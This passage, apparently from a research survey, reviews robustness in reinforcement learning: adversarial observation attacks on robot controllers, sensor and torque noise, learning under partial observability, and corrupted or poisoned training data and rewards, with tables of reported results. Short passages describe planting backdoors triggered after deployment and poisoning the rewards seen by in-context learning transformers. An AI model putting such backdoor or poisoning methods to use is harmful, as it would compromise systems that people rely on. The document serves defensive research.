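Because the attacker's problem is an MDP, the attacker can also learn by trial and error. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) traces this approach to SA-RL and PA-AD, two methods that train an adversary by reinforcement learning. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains that such an adversary can be a second network that receives the observation and outputs a change to add to it, without access to the victim's internals.

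*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) assumes even less. Its attacker starts with recordings of the task being done safely, possibly by a different controller, and uses them to build a substitute policy and a model of the safety constraints. At each control step, it searches for a change to the observations that would mislead the substitute. The attacker never needs to test inputs on the victim beforehand, but it must read and alter the live observations, so securing the link between sensor and controller would block the attack even if hiding the network would not.

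Other recent work studies which parts of an observation to perturb. A robot's observation may contain dozens of numbers, and some matter much more than others. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the size of the gradients to concentrate changes on the most influential numbers, and reports larger losses of reward and speed than earlier attacks caused. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a four-wheeled robot that must avoid hazards on its way to a goal, and compares changes spread evenly over the observation with changes concentrated on the robot's frontal direction. The limit ε on the change to each number therefore doesn't fully describe an attack, since the same limit permits both kinds of change.

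### When are the training observations true?

The SA-MDP and the experiments above use true states as their reference. Zhang and colleagues do not formally assume clean training, but the set B(s) surrounds the true state s, and their training penalty compares the policy's action at s with its actions at nearby states.

A simulator can provide clean training data because the program calculates every position and speed. A laboratory can come close if fixed cameras track a robot more accurately than its onboard sensors do. The data are not clean when a robot learns outdoors from its own sensors, when an offline dataset comes from the logs of ageing machines, or when a deployed system continues to learn. Suppose the position recorded during training was wrong by 0.05, and the designer made the policy robust to changes of up to 0.05 around that recorded position. After deployment, an error of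 0.05 from the true position in the opposite direction would produce a reading 0.10 away from the recorded one, which is outside the range the policy was designed to handle.

### HalfCheetah with and without noise in training

Gu and colleagues also tested how clean-trained PPO agents cope with the same noise on HalfCheetah. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 and affected either the observations or the actions. The experiments included agents trained with the noise (the in-training setting) and clean-trained agents that encountered it only in the test (post-training).

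Returns fell as the noise increased, and they fell most for agents trained without noise. Gu and colleagues plot the returns without tabulating them and use three random seeds for single-agent experiments, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size. Training and testing also used the same kind of noise, which is the most favourable case for training with noise. An agent trained with noise of standard deviation 0.1 might benefit less if the real sensor failed in some other way.

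Their appendix uses the label "post-training" for the reverse experiment, in which PPO trained with noisy rewards and then ran without disturbance.

### Legged robots with faulty motors

A policy can also fail when its observations are correct. If a motor delivers less torque than the policy requested, the robot drifts into unfamiliar positions that the policy must handle well. Ayabe and colleagues tested whether offline training makes policies more vulnerable to this problem, using Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant.

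The study compared three offline methods with three online ones. BCQ limits the agent to actions that resemble those in the dataset, TD3+BC adds a term that pulls the policy towards the dataset's actions, and IQL avoids estimating the value of actions that the dataset lacks. The online methods were PPO, SAC and TD3, the actor-critic method that TD3+BC builds on. The offline agents first learned from "expert" datasets, which a well-trained policy had collected.

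Each disturbance multiplied the torque at every joint by a factor that stayed fixed for the whole episode, as a worn motor might. The torques could change by up to 30% for Hopper and HalfCheetah and up to 50% for Ant. In the random condition, the factors came from a uniform distribution. In the adversarial condition, differential evolution started with 45 to 120 candidate sets of factors, combined them over 30 generations and kept those that lowered the return most. This search requires running the policy many times but needs no gradients. The table gives average returns over the three methods in each group, with 1,000 test episodes per method and condition.

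| Robot | Training | No disturbance | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

Random disturbance did much more harm here than random observation noise did to Zhang and colleagues' PPO agents. The offline agents lost between 28% and 36% of their return. The disturbances were large, and each lasted the whole episode, so its effects could not cancel out from one step to the next. Returns also varied widely between episodes. TD3+BC on Hopper averaged 2,027 with a standard deviation of 1,394, as one would expect if some sets of factors were harmless and others made the robot fall early.

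Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline methods are more vulnerable than online ones. Under adversarial disturbance on HalfCheetah, the offline agents kept 6% of their return and the online agents kept 58%. The difference was also large on Ant. On Hopper, however, the offline agents kept 15% and the online agents 14%, so neither group was more robust in relative terms. Perhaps few policies of any kind could walk well under Hopper's worst torques. As *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out, a strong enough attack can make a task effectively unsolvable, and then a low return is weak evidence about the policy.

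### The role of the dataset

Ayabe and colleagues suspected that the expert datasets were too narrow. An expert repeats the same efficient movements, so its data contain few examples of a robot in an awkward position. They retrained the offline agents on "medium" data, from a less-trained policy, and on "medium-expert" data, which combine medium and expert data. Each cell gives the average return without disturbance, then under adversarial disturbance.

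| Robot | Expert data | Medium-expert data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,533 → 376 | 2,289 → 462 | 1,733 → 649 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,814 → 595 | 9,756 → 1,817 | 5,536 → 3,281 |
| Ant | 4,467 → −1,280 | 4,323 → 1,459 | 3,980 → 1,711 |

(The paper prints 700 for Hopper's adversarial average on medium-expert data, but the results for its three methods average 462.)

Agents trained on less expert data withstood the attack better. To measure the variety in the data, Ayabe and colleagues grouped the state-action pairs into 100 clusters. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the medium data were spread more evenly across the clusters than the expert data. For Hopper, the spread was almost identical in both datasets, and Hopper also gained the least robustness.

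Factors other than variety may explain the difference. HalfCheetah agents trained on medium data earned only half the clean return of those trained on expert data, and a slower gait may be harder to disrupt. The medium-expert results for Ant are stronger evidence for variety, since clean return fell by only 3% while return under attack rose from −1,280 to 1,459. However, the combined dataset was also twice as large, which may have contributed to the improvement.

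These results also weaken the case against offline learning itself. With medium data, the offline HalfCheetah agents kept 59% of their return under attack, about the same as the online agents. The offline Ant agents kept 43%, compared with 25% for the online ones. Much of the difference in the first comparison may therefore have come from the expert data or the style of movement it taught.

### Why altering the recorded actions did not help

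If varied data help, adding disturbances to the dataset might help too. Ayabe and colleagues altered the torques in the expert datasets, either at random or with the adversarial factors, and retrained the offline agents. They limited the disturbance to 30% for all three robots, so the figures for Ant differ from those above.

| Robot | Original expert data | Randomly altered actions | Adversarially altered actions |
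|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,533 → 376 | 2,525 → 444 | 454 → 333 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,814 → 595 | 8,687 → 437 | 857 → 21 |
| Ant | 4,467 → 1,689 | 4,438 → 2,036 | 1,069 → 233 |

Ayabe and colleagues found that random changes during training brought small gains on Hopper and Ant and a loss on HalfCheetah, with no significant improvement overall. Adversarial changes during training ruined the policies even when they were tested without disturbance.

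Training on the altered data teaches the agent to adjust in the wrong direction, because Ayabe and colleagues changed the recorded actions but kept the original rewards and next states. Suppose a torque of 1.0 produced a good stride, and the altered record shows 0.7 followed by the same stride. An agent that learns from this record will request 0.7. If a weak motor then delivers 30% less than requested, the joint receives 0.49. The agent would have to request about 1.43 for the joint to receive the original 1.0.

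Consistent with this explanation, agents trained on adversarially altered actions did better with random disturbance than with none, averaging 1,805 against 857 on HalfCheetah and 1,459 against 1,069 on Ant. Random changes to the torques would sometimes have undone the error the agents had learned.

The experiment therefore shows that one way of adding disturbance fails, namely one in which the recorded consequences of actions are false. An online agent that trains with a weak motor experiences what the motor actually does, and can learn to request more torque. Ayabe and colleagues suggest giving offline agents the same opportunity by briefly training them online after they have learned from the dataset.

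## Can an agent learn while its observations are wrong?

An agent can often learn from a faulty sensor, but the policy it learns is suited to that sensor, and some algorithms stop learning once the noise passes a certain level. Most of the agents in the previous section had correct observations during training. In this section, the observations are noisy from the first step, and the agent never receives clean data.

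### The merged policy

In the SN-MDP of Sun and colleagues, N(v | s) is the probability that the agent observes v when the true state is s. The value of a policy π under this noise satisfies

Ṽ(s) = Σₐ Σᵥ N(v | s) π(a | v) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

Only N and π depend on the reading v. Adding up their product over all possible readings gives what Sun and colleagues call the merged policy:

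π′(a | s) = Σᵥ N(v | s) π(a | v)

The merged policy π′ averages the agent's choices over the readings that a state can produce. Substituting it into the first equation gives the ordinary Bellman equation for π′. Running π with the noisy sensor therefore gives the same expected return as running π′ with a perfect one.

For example, the can robot searches when its gauge reads "high" and recharges when it reads "low". If the gauge is wrong one time in ten, the merged policy searches 90% of the time on a high battery and 10% of the time on a low one. Its return is the 15.3 given earlier, against 16.9 with a perfect gauge. No policy that reacts only to the current reading can reach 16.9. If the robot searches with probability p on "high" and q on "low", its chances of searching in the two true states differ by 0.8 × (p − q), which is at most 0.8, while under the best policy they differ by 1.

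Sun and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the first equation converges under random noise, as the SA-MDP's equation does under the worst adversary. But the estimates converge to the values of the merged policy, which may differ greatly from the policy the designer intended. In the left-or-right example, "follow the sensor" should earn 1. If the sensor is always wrong, the merged policy is "go to the wrong side", and the estimates converge to −1.

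Different policies can also have the same merged policy. If the can robot's gauge is wrong half the time, "search on high, recharge on low" and its opposite both make the robot search or recharge with equal probability, whatever its true charge. Their returns are therefore identical, and the robot cannot learn which policy would be better with a correct gauge.

The proof applies to evaluating a fixed policy with one value stored for each true state, but a real learner knows only the readings and has to store its estimates under those. The proof shows that the noisy problem has well-defined values, but not that a learner will find them. Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for distributional methods, so these results give no reason to prefer them.

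### Why one reading is not enough

Observation noise turns an MDP into a POMDP, because a reading no longer identifies the state. Action noise does not have this effect. As Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) explain in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, if the executed action ã varies randomly around the chosen action a with probability density ρ(ã | a), the randomness can be absorbed into new transition probabilities:

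P′(s′ | s, a) = ∫ P(s′ | s, ã) ρ(ã | a) dã

The agent still observes the true state and faces an ordinary MDP, only a more random one.

Under observation noise, the best action depends on the whole history of observations and actions. Equivalently, it depends on the *belief*, the probability of each state given that history (*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Treating the belief as the state turns the problem back into a fully observed MDP. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) starts from this result.

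Suppose the can robot leaves its charger with a high battery and searches once, after which the battery is low with probability 20%. The gauge, wrong one time in ten, now reads "low". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the battery really is low is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If the gauge had read "low" while the robot was still on its charger with a full battery, the probability would have been zero, and the robot should have ignored the reading. A memoryless policy must respond the same way both times.

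Exact beliefs require too much computation in most tasks, so deep reinforcement learning usually gives the network a memory that summarizes the history in a learned list of numbers.

### When does memory help?

Memory helps most when earlier observations contain information that the current one lacks. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) tested this on robot air hockey, where the robot has to save shots even though the puck sometimes disappears from its observations. A policy without memory did well while the puck was visible but got worse as the blackouts lengthened. With 5 mm of noise in the puck's position and a 400-millisecond blackout, the simplest linear memory saved 98.5% of shots, while a more complex nonlinear network saved 92.9%. The noise lowered the nonlinear network's save rate by 3.9 percentage points but barely changed the linear memory's.

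Memory also lets an agent average out random errors. If an object is not moving, the average of four independent readings typically has half the error of one. Averaging does not remove a constant offset, however many readings there are. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) trained a robot hand with random errors of 1 cm (one standard deviation) in its camera-based position estimates. Performance stayed above 60% when the random errors grew to 3 cm. When the test added a constant offset instead, the policy did worse on a syringe task at the larger offsets than one that had no position estimates and relied on the hand's joint sensors.

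A third limit on memory is that the learning rule itself may go wrong. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) studies an exactly solvable control problem in which the agent observes only one of the system's two coordinates. The ideal controller estimates the hidden coordinate with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with each new observation, and acts as if the estimate were true. The best memoryless policy has a control cost only 10.4% higher than this ideal.

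Actor-critic learning nevertheless moves away from that policy. The hidden coordinate keeps moving the visible one, but the critic estimates values from the visible coordinate alone, so it attributes the movement to that coordinate. It therefore overestimates how fast costs rise away from zero. The curvature of its value estimate is 16.7, while the true figure is 1.11. The actor then corrects too strongly, and the average update vanishes only at a policy whose cost is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless one. Six simulated runs began at the best memoryless policy and all left it, though Gözel does not prove that they would eventually reach the worse one.

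In Gözel's deep-learning experiments, giving the agent past observations did not help, but making it count rewards over more steps before relying on its own value estimates did. The task had a hidden coordinate and no sensor noise, and Gözel doesn't claim that memory is useless in general. Still, the result shows that adding memory to fix partial observability can leave most of the performance loss in place.

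In Gözel's analysis, a critic that receives the full state does not have this bias. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that a simulator can provide that state during training even if the deployed policy will not have it.

### How noise can make learning diverge

So far the estimates have converged, if sometimes to the wrong place. They may also grow without limit. Linear temporal-difference (TD) learning shows how. It describes each state by a list of features x and estimates the state's value as w · x, where w is a list of learned weights. After each transition, it updates the weights:

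w ← w + α(r + γ w · x′ − w · x) x

Here α is the step size and x′ holds the features of the next state.

In an invented case, one feature equals 1 in every state, the reward is 1 per step and γ = 0.9, so the true value is 10. If the sensor reports the feature as 1.2 every time, the update stops when 1 + 1.08w − 1.2w = 0. This gives w ≈ 8.33, and the estimated value, 1.2 × 8.33, is still 10 despite the sensor error. If only the next state's feature is reported as 1.2, the change in w is α(1 + 0.08w), which is positive and gets larger as w grows, so w never settles.

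In general, convergence depends on the matrix

A = XᵀD(I − γP)X

The rows of X are the states' features, D holds the frequency with which each state occurs, and P holds the transition probabilities. If A is positive definite, the average update pulls the weights back towards a single solution. Sun and colleagues add a matrix E of errors to the features and derive conditions that are sufficient for convergence:

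| Which features are wrong | Condition needed in addition to A being positive definite |
|---|---|
| Current and next state, in the same way | None |
| Current state only | (X + E)ᵀDPE is positive definite |
| Next state only | −XᵀDPE is positive definite |

The theorem in the body of their paper presents the current-state condition as if it applied to all noisy observations, but the appendix shows that consistent errors need no extra condition. Ordinary sensor error is usually consistent because two successive transitions share the same reading, so it is the mildest case for linear TD learning, though neural networks have no such guarantee.

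### Squared errors and bounded gradients

Sun and colleagues' second explanation for divergence concerns the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. DQN and SAC use the squared difference between a target U and the estimate w · x. The sensitivity of this loss to the input, its gradient, has size

|U − w · x| × ‖w‖

and so grows with the noise. If w is 10, the true input is 1 and the target is 10, the error is zero. Noise of 0.5 raises the estimate to 15 and the gradient to 50. Noise of 5 raises the estimate to 60 and the gradient to 500.

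C51 instead compares its predicted probability fᵢ for each of its k bins with a target probability pᵢ. Its loss is −Σ pᵢ log fᵢ, and in the linear case the gradient with respect to the input has the same size as

Σᵢ (pᵢ − fᵢ) wᵢ

No difference between two probabilities can exceed 1, so if no wᵢ is longer than l, the gradient is at most k × l, however large the noise. In fact, the gradient is at most 2l, because the absolute differences between two probability distributions add up to at most 2. For a neural network, both the squared-error formula and the limit for C51 are multiplied by a factor L, which measures how sharply the network's internal features respond to its input.

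This is a plausible reason for C51 to be more stable, but it doesn't prove that C51 converges. The argument assumes that the weights stay bounded, but divergence usually means that the weights grow without limit. It also concerns the gradient with respect to the input, whereas training follows the gradient with respect to the weights. In the linear case, the gradient with respect to the weights can grow with the square of the input under squared error. Under C51's loss it grows only in proportion to the input, which is slower but still has no fixed limit.

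### Do distributional methods learn better under noise?

Sun and colleagues tested the idea in experiments released in 2021 and revised in 2023. They compared DQN with C51 and with QRDQN, another distributional method, which learns quantiles of the return, such as its median. The tasks were CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill) and the Atari games Breakout and Qbert. The random noise was Gaussian, and the attack used three steps of PGD within a budget ε. They ran each algorithm 200 times on the two simple control tasks but only three times on the Atari games. The table gives their robustness ratio, which is each algorithm's return when trained with noise as a percentage of its noise-free return.

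| Task | Disturbance during training | DQN | QRDQN | C51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Random, 0.05 | 44.2 | 54.5 | 67.0 |
| CartPole | Random, 0.1 | 28.6 | 43.4 | 47.3 |
| CartPole | Attack, ε = 0.05 | 34.8 | 26.0 | 75.6 |
| CartPole | Attack, ε = 0.1 | 18.6 | 24.8 | 70.6 |
| Breakout | Random, 0.01 | 59.1 | 81.1 | 146.5 |
| Breakout | Random, 0.05 | about 0 | 73.1 | 88.7 |
| Breakout | Attack, ε = 0.0005 | 29.8 | 107.1 | 61.0 |
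| Breakout | Attack, ε = 0.001 | about 0 | 132.6 | 6.3 |
| MountainCar | Random, 0.0125 | 32.4 | 79.0 | – |
| MountainCar | Attack, ε = 0.1 | 32.5 | 44.7 | – |
| Qbert | Random, 0.05 | 10.8 | 34.5 | – |
| Qbert | Attack, ε = 0.005 | 6.3 | 32.9 | – |

QRDQN kept a larger share of its return than DQN in eleven of the twelve conditions. The exception was CartPole under the weaker attack, where QRDQN kept 26.0% and DQN kept 34.8%. C51 kept a larger share than DQN in all eight conditions that included it. Sun and colleagues suggest that the ratios above 100% occurred because a little noise helped the agent explore, but with three runs per algorithm, they could also be due to chance.

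The results of the Breakout attack at ε = 0.001 fit the theory badly. C51, which the gradient limit covers, kept only 6.3% of its return, while QRDQN, which the limit does not cover, did better than it had without noise. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that factors other than gradients may contribute to the robustness of distributional methods, such as the richer information these methods learn.

On simulated robots, Sun and colleagues ran SAC and a version of it with C51's loss five times each, under attack:

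| Task | Budget ε | SAC | SAC with C51's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.02 | about 0 | 74.0 |
| Ant | 0.03 | about 0 | 48.3 |
| Ant | 0.1 | about 0 | 20.5 |
| Humanoidstandup | 0.03 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| Humanoidstandup | 0.1 | 81.7 | 87.1 |

The difference is very large on Ant but close to zero on Humanoidstandup, in which a simulated person has to get up from the ground. Exploding gradients do not always ruin a policy. SAC's gradients on Humanoidstandup grew to infinity late in training in one condition, but SAC lost less than a fifth of its return in both tabulated conditions.

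In the main DQN experiments, the noise affected only the current state in each update, which limits how well the results apply to real sensors. When Sun and colleagues disturbed the current and next states together, DQN and QRDQN both converged on all four tasks, to a level that depended on the noise strength. DQN's collapse to about 0% on Breakout may therefore be due as much to the mismatch between the two observations as to the noise itself.

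### Divergence with consistent noise

Later work shows that consistent noise can also cause divergence when the learner is a neural network. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC on three simulated walking and running tasks, adding Gaussian noise to each observation once, before the agent received it, so the same wrong reading served as the next state in one transition and the current state in the following one. On quadruped-run, where a four-legged robot must run, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 sent SAC's Q-values far above any realistic return, and training never recovered.

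*Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* (2025) found a similar threshold for an agent learning to stabilize a chaotic system from 64 sensors. The agent succeeded with noise of up to 5%. At 10% and above, its policy deteriorated and the error in its value estimates diverged.

Bordne and Biedenkapp asked why random errors with an average of zero do lasting harm, since they should cancel out over a long training run. They hypothesized that the early data have too much influence. Neural networks can lose *plasticity*, the ability to fit new data, after training heavily on old data, and an agent's oldest data come from its worst policy. If the network has fitted the errors in those first samples, later samples may not correct them.

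To test this, Bordne and Biedenkapp reinitialized the networks every 200,000 steps in a run of one million. Averaged over the three tasks, the advantage of these resets over ordinary SAC grew with the observation noise, as the hypothesis predicts. But resets did not help on walker-run, the easiest task, where noise seemed to preserve plasticity. On humanoid-walk, all the methods did about equally badly at the highest noise level. In the worst failures, diverging Q-values did more damage than the gradual loss of plasticity. They conclude that keeping the value estimates stable matters more than preventing the network from overfitting its early data. Sun and colleagues also emphasize stability, though their remedy is different.

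Another result suggests that noise damages learning itself, besides making the task harder. Bordne and Biedenkapp report that Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, trained PPO and SAC agents to balance a pole on a cart. Agents trained with observation noise did worse than those trained without it, whatever the noise level in the test. On that task, a designer with a noisy sensor would have done better to train on clean data, if any had been available.

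### Navigation with noisy range sensors

Sun and colleagues' model leaves the rewards correct, but a robot that works out its own reward from its observations can get the reward wrong when those observations are wrong. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using 64 LiDAR readings, which measure distances with a laser. Its goal is the set of LiDAR readings it would receive at the target position. In one experiment, Gaussian noise of 2.5%, 5% or 7.5% disturbed every reading during both training and testing.

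W-GCSL, a baseline method, gives a reward of 1 if the current readings are within 0.1 of the goal's readings. Noise of 0.025 on each of 64 readings moves the whole set by about 0.025 × √64 = 0.2, so a robot standing exactly on its target would usually appear to have missed it. The share of samples that earned a reward fell from about 64% to 3% at the mildest noise level, so the method had almost nothing to learn from.

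Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues propose GCSL-NF, which trains a network to judge whether two observations are close together in time on the robot's own journeys. It uses that judgement, rather than the distance between readings, to decide whether an attempt came near its goal. Noise changes the readings but not their order in time, so the comparison remains informative. Over five runs per condition, GCSL-NF kept learning under mild and moderate sensor noise, while the two baselines improved little or failed. At 7.5% noise, GCSL-NF also made only marginal progress.

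In a separate experiment, a random action sometimes replaced the one the robot had chosen. At the same nominal percentages, this did more harm than the sensor noise. Glossop and colleagues had found the opposite, that agents coped better with disturbed actions than with disturbed observations, and so had Bordne and Biedenkapp on their harder tasks. But replacing 5% of a robot's actions is not the same size of disturbance as adding 5% noise to its readings, so these results do not establish which kind of disturbance is worse in general.

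### Learning from unreliable event detectors

Some tasks require an agent to remember what has happened. An office robot that must fetch coffee and then deliver it needs to know whether it has the coffee. A *reward machine* tracks such progress as a small set of stages and moves between them when certain events occur. If a detector falsely reports "coffee", the robot may go to the office without any coffee.

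*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method that learns the stages of a task and the policy while the detectors make mistakes. It treats each detection as uncertain evidence. In the paper's example, two of the 108 squares in an office contain a coffee machine, and the detector is right 99% of the time. When it reports coffee, the probability that the square has a coffee machine is only 65%, because the detector can raise a false alarm on any of the other 106 squares. The agent keeps a probability for each stage of the task, updates these probabilities after every detection, and gives them to its policy. They are the belief from POMDP theory, reduced to a few numbers by the structure of the task.

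Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with two alternatives on three office tasks. The detector for the first required event (the first two in one task) was correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Prob-IRM solved all three tasks at 100% and 90%, but at 80% it did worse on the hardest task, which requires visiting four places in order. A method that also learns a reward machine but assumes every detection is correct worked with perfect detectors and got much worse with noisy ones. PPO with an LSTM, a general-purpose neural memory, never completed the tasks reliably, even with perfect detectors, so its failure is better explained by the difficulty of learning what to remember than by noise.

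Task length was a more serious limit. With 80% detectors, performance began to fall when tasks involved four places and dropped sharply at five, because the agent rarely recorded a successful attempt free of detection errors. Prob-IRM also depends on some information being accurate. The agent always knows whether an attempt has succeeded or failed, how reliable its detectors are and, in the office, its exact position.

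In one test where all the relevant detectors were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than an agent with a correct, handcrafted reward machine. The handcrafted machine allowed for coffee and office appearing on the same square, so at every step there was a small chance that two false alarms would mark the task as complete. Those chances added up over a long episode, and attempts ended too early. The machine that Prob-IRM learned from noisy data was slower to mark the task as complete.

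## What if the training data or rewards are corrupted?

An agent that learns from false rewards can end up with the wrong goal, and its training results may look better than those of an agent that learned the right one. Suppose the can robot's counter adds two imaginary cans on every step the robot spends waiting. Waiting now appears to earn 3 points a step instead of 1. Since waiting uses no battery, the best policy appears to be to wait forever, for a return of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30. The true return from waiting is 10, compared with 16.9 for the policy that is actually best, but the robot can't detect the loss from its data. If the gauge were noisy but the rewards were true, a bad action would at least lower the score.

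Reward errors mislead in this way only if they favour some actions over others. If the counter adds and misses cans equally often whatever the robot does, each action's average reward stays the same, and the robot just needs more trials to estimate it.

### Accidents and attacks

Much corruption is accidental. A clock error can pair each action with the next step's reward, and people who label data make mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62%). Automatic checkers make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected. The audit found that 38.5% of them were correct, and most of these differed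 from the expected answer only in language, formatting or notation.

In a poisoning attack, an attacker chooses how to corrupt the data or rewards, and may want to lower the agent's return or make it adopt a particular policy. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) lists earlier attacks on rewards, transitions, states and actions. Researchers usually limit both the share of the data an attacker can change and the size of each change, and they specify what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker, for example, adjusts the false rewards based on how the agent has behaved so far. An attacker needs access to an offline dataset only once, before training, but usually needs continued access to an online learner's rewards or sensors.

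Backdoors, which are planted during training and triggered after deployment, are hard to find by testing. For example, a robot with a backdoor that makes it halt when it sees a certain sticker will perform well in any test without the sticker.

Defences designed for only training or only testing can miss a backdoor. A policy that withstands changes of 1/255 to every pixel is not guaranteed to withstand a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. A learner that discounts unusual records may still accept the ones that plant the backdoor, because those records are consistent with one another.

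### Limiting the influence of false records

Offline learners cannot collect new data to outweigh corrupted samples, so they need other ways to limit the influence of those samples. Yang, Zhong and colleagues built RIQL, a more robust version of IQL. Xu and colleagues explain that RIQL uses the Huber loss and quantile estimates.

The Huber loss treats small errors like the squared error but grows more slowly for large ones. For a prediction error u and a threshold δ, it is

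½u² if |u| ≤ δ, and δ(|u| − ½δ) otherwise

Suppose nine records of an action give a reward of 1 and a corrupted tenth gives −30. Minimizing the squared error gives the average, −2.1, so the action looks harmful. Minimizing the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives about 0.89, because each record's gradient has a magnitude of at most 1. However, the Huber loss doesn't identify which records are corrupted, so if six of the ten gave −30, the estimate would be about −29.3.

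Quantile estimates address a similar problem in the value networks. Offline methods often train several networks to estimate Q-values and use the lowest estimate. The estimates tend to differ for actions that are rare in the data, so using the lowest discourages the agent from trying those actions. But corrupted data can make one network's estimate far too low. If five networks estimate −40, 9.5, 10, 10.2 and 10.4, the minimum is −40. The 25% quantile is 9.5, which is still cautious but doesn't depend on the single worst estimate.

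### Learning without Q-values

False rewards can spread through Q-values, because the estimate for one state becomes part of the learning target for the state before it. The Decision Transformer avoids this by predicting actions directly. It learns to predict the next action in the data from recent states and actions and the *return-to-go* at each step, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. When the model is used, the designer specifies a high return and the model predicts an action consistent with it.

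A false reward still corrupts the return-to-go at every earlier step of its episode, and a false action is still a wrong answer to learn from. Xu and colleagues therefore add three defences, and call the result the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT):

1. *Embedding dropout* randomly removes parts of the network's internal representation of each input during training, so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one feature.
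2. *Gaussian weighting* gives less weight to actions and rewards that the model predicts badly. The weight is exp(−β × error²), so with β = 1 an error of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gets 0.02.
3. *Iterative correction* starts halfway through training. It replaces recorded actions or rewards with the model's own predictions if the prediction errors are far outside the usual range.

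The last two assume that false records are harder to predict than true ones. A rare but correct action could also look like an error, so they might reduce its influence or remove it from the dataset.

The main experiments used nine simulated tasks: three with walking or running robots, three in a kitchen, and three with a robot hand. To make learning harder, Xu and colleagues kept only 10% of the walking data and 1% of the hand data. They then corrupted 30% of the states, actions or rewards at random. False rewards ranged from −30 to 30. The table gives scores from a clean test, averaged over four runs, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions.

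| What was corrupted | Behaviour cloning | RIQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 27.2 | 25.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Actions | 26.6 | 28.0 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Rewards | 38.9 | 34.7 | 50.9 | 63.5 |

RDT had the highest score in 24 of the 27 combinations of task and corruption. Behaviour cloning never uses rewards, so corrupting them cannot affect it. With corrupted rewards, RIQL scored lower than behaviour cloning, so ignoring the rewards would have been better on these small datasets. When an attacker chose the corruption, the average scores over all tasks were 54.3 for RDT, 41.7 for the Decision Transformer and 30.1 for RIQL.

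RDT's advantage over Q-value methods depends on how much data there is. With the full walking datasets, RIQL outscored RDT by 60.4 to 59.0 under reward corruption and by 57.8 to 54.0 under action corruption. Xu and colleagues note that RIQL might have scored higher with longer training. RDT still led by 46.9 to 22.7 under state corruption, although its performance fell when a high proportion of states were corrupted. RDT corrects recorded actions and rewards but not states.

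### Corrupted training followed by disturbed testing

In the combined test mentioned earlier, Xu and colleagues disturbed the observations of agents that had trained on corrupted data. One version used random disturbances. The other drew 50 random disturbances at each step and applied the one that most changed the action of a separately trained IQL policy.

After training on the same corrupted data, RDT stayed stable up to the largest disturbance tested, while the scores of the Decision Transformer and RIQL dropped sharply as the test disturbance grew. RORL, which was designed for disturbances during testing, failed. It makes a policy respond similarly to neighbouring observations, which helps little if the policy has learned the wrong response.

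These results suggest that neither kind of robustness implies the other. RORL's protection at testing time did not help it learn from corrupted data, and RIQL's defences against corrupted data did not keep its performance steady when it was disturbed at testing time. RDT did well at both, but this doesn't show that one ability produced the other, because its embedding dropout trains the network to cope with incomplete information, which could help in both situations.

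The second kind of disturbance was also a fairly weak attack, because it targeted a different policy from the one being tested. RDT might do worse against an attacker who searched for RDT's own weaknesses, just as the Walker2d agent described earlier withstood a weak attack but not a strong one.

### Poisoning an agent whose parameters are frozen

False rewards can also mislead an agent after training if it takes rewards as input. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) is trained on many tasks to predict the best action from a record of past states, actions and rewards. In a new task, its parameters stay fixed but its choices improve as the record grows, which is called *in-context reinforcement learning*. An attacker who falsifies the rewards in the record corrupts what the agent learns about the new task.

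Sasnauskas and colleagues adapted DPT to this threat and called the result adversarially trained DPT (AT-DPT). They trained it on 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. In every round, the attackers learned to lower the agent's true return by altering the rewards, and the model learned to predict the best action from the altered record.

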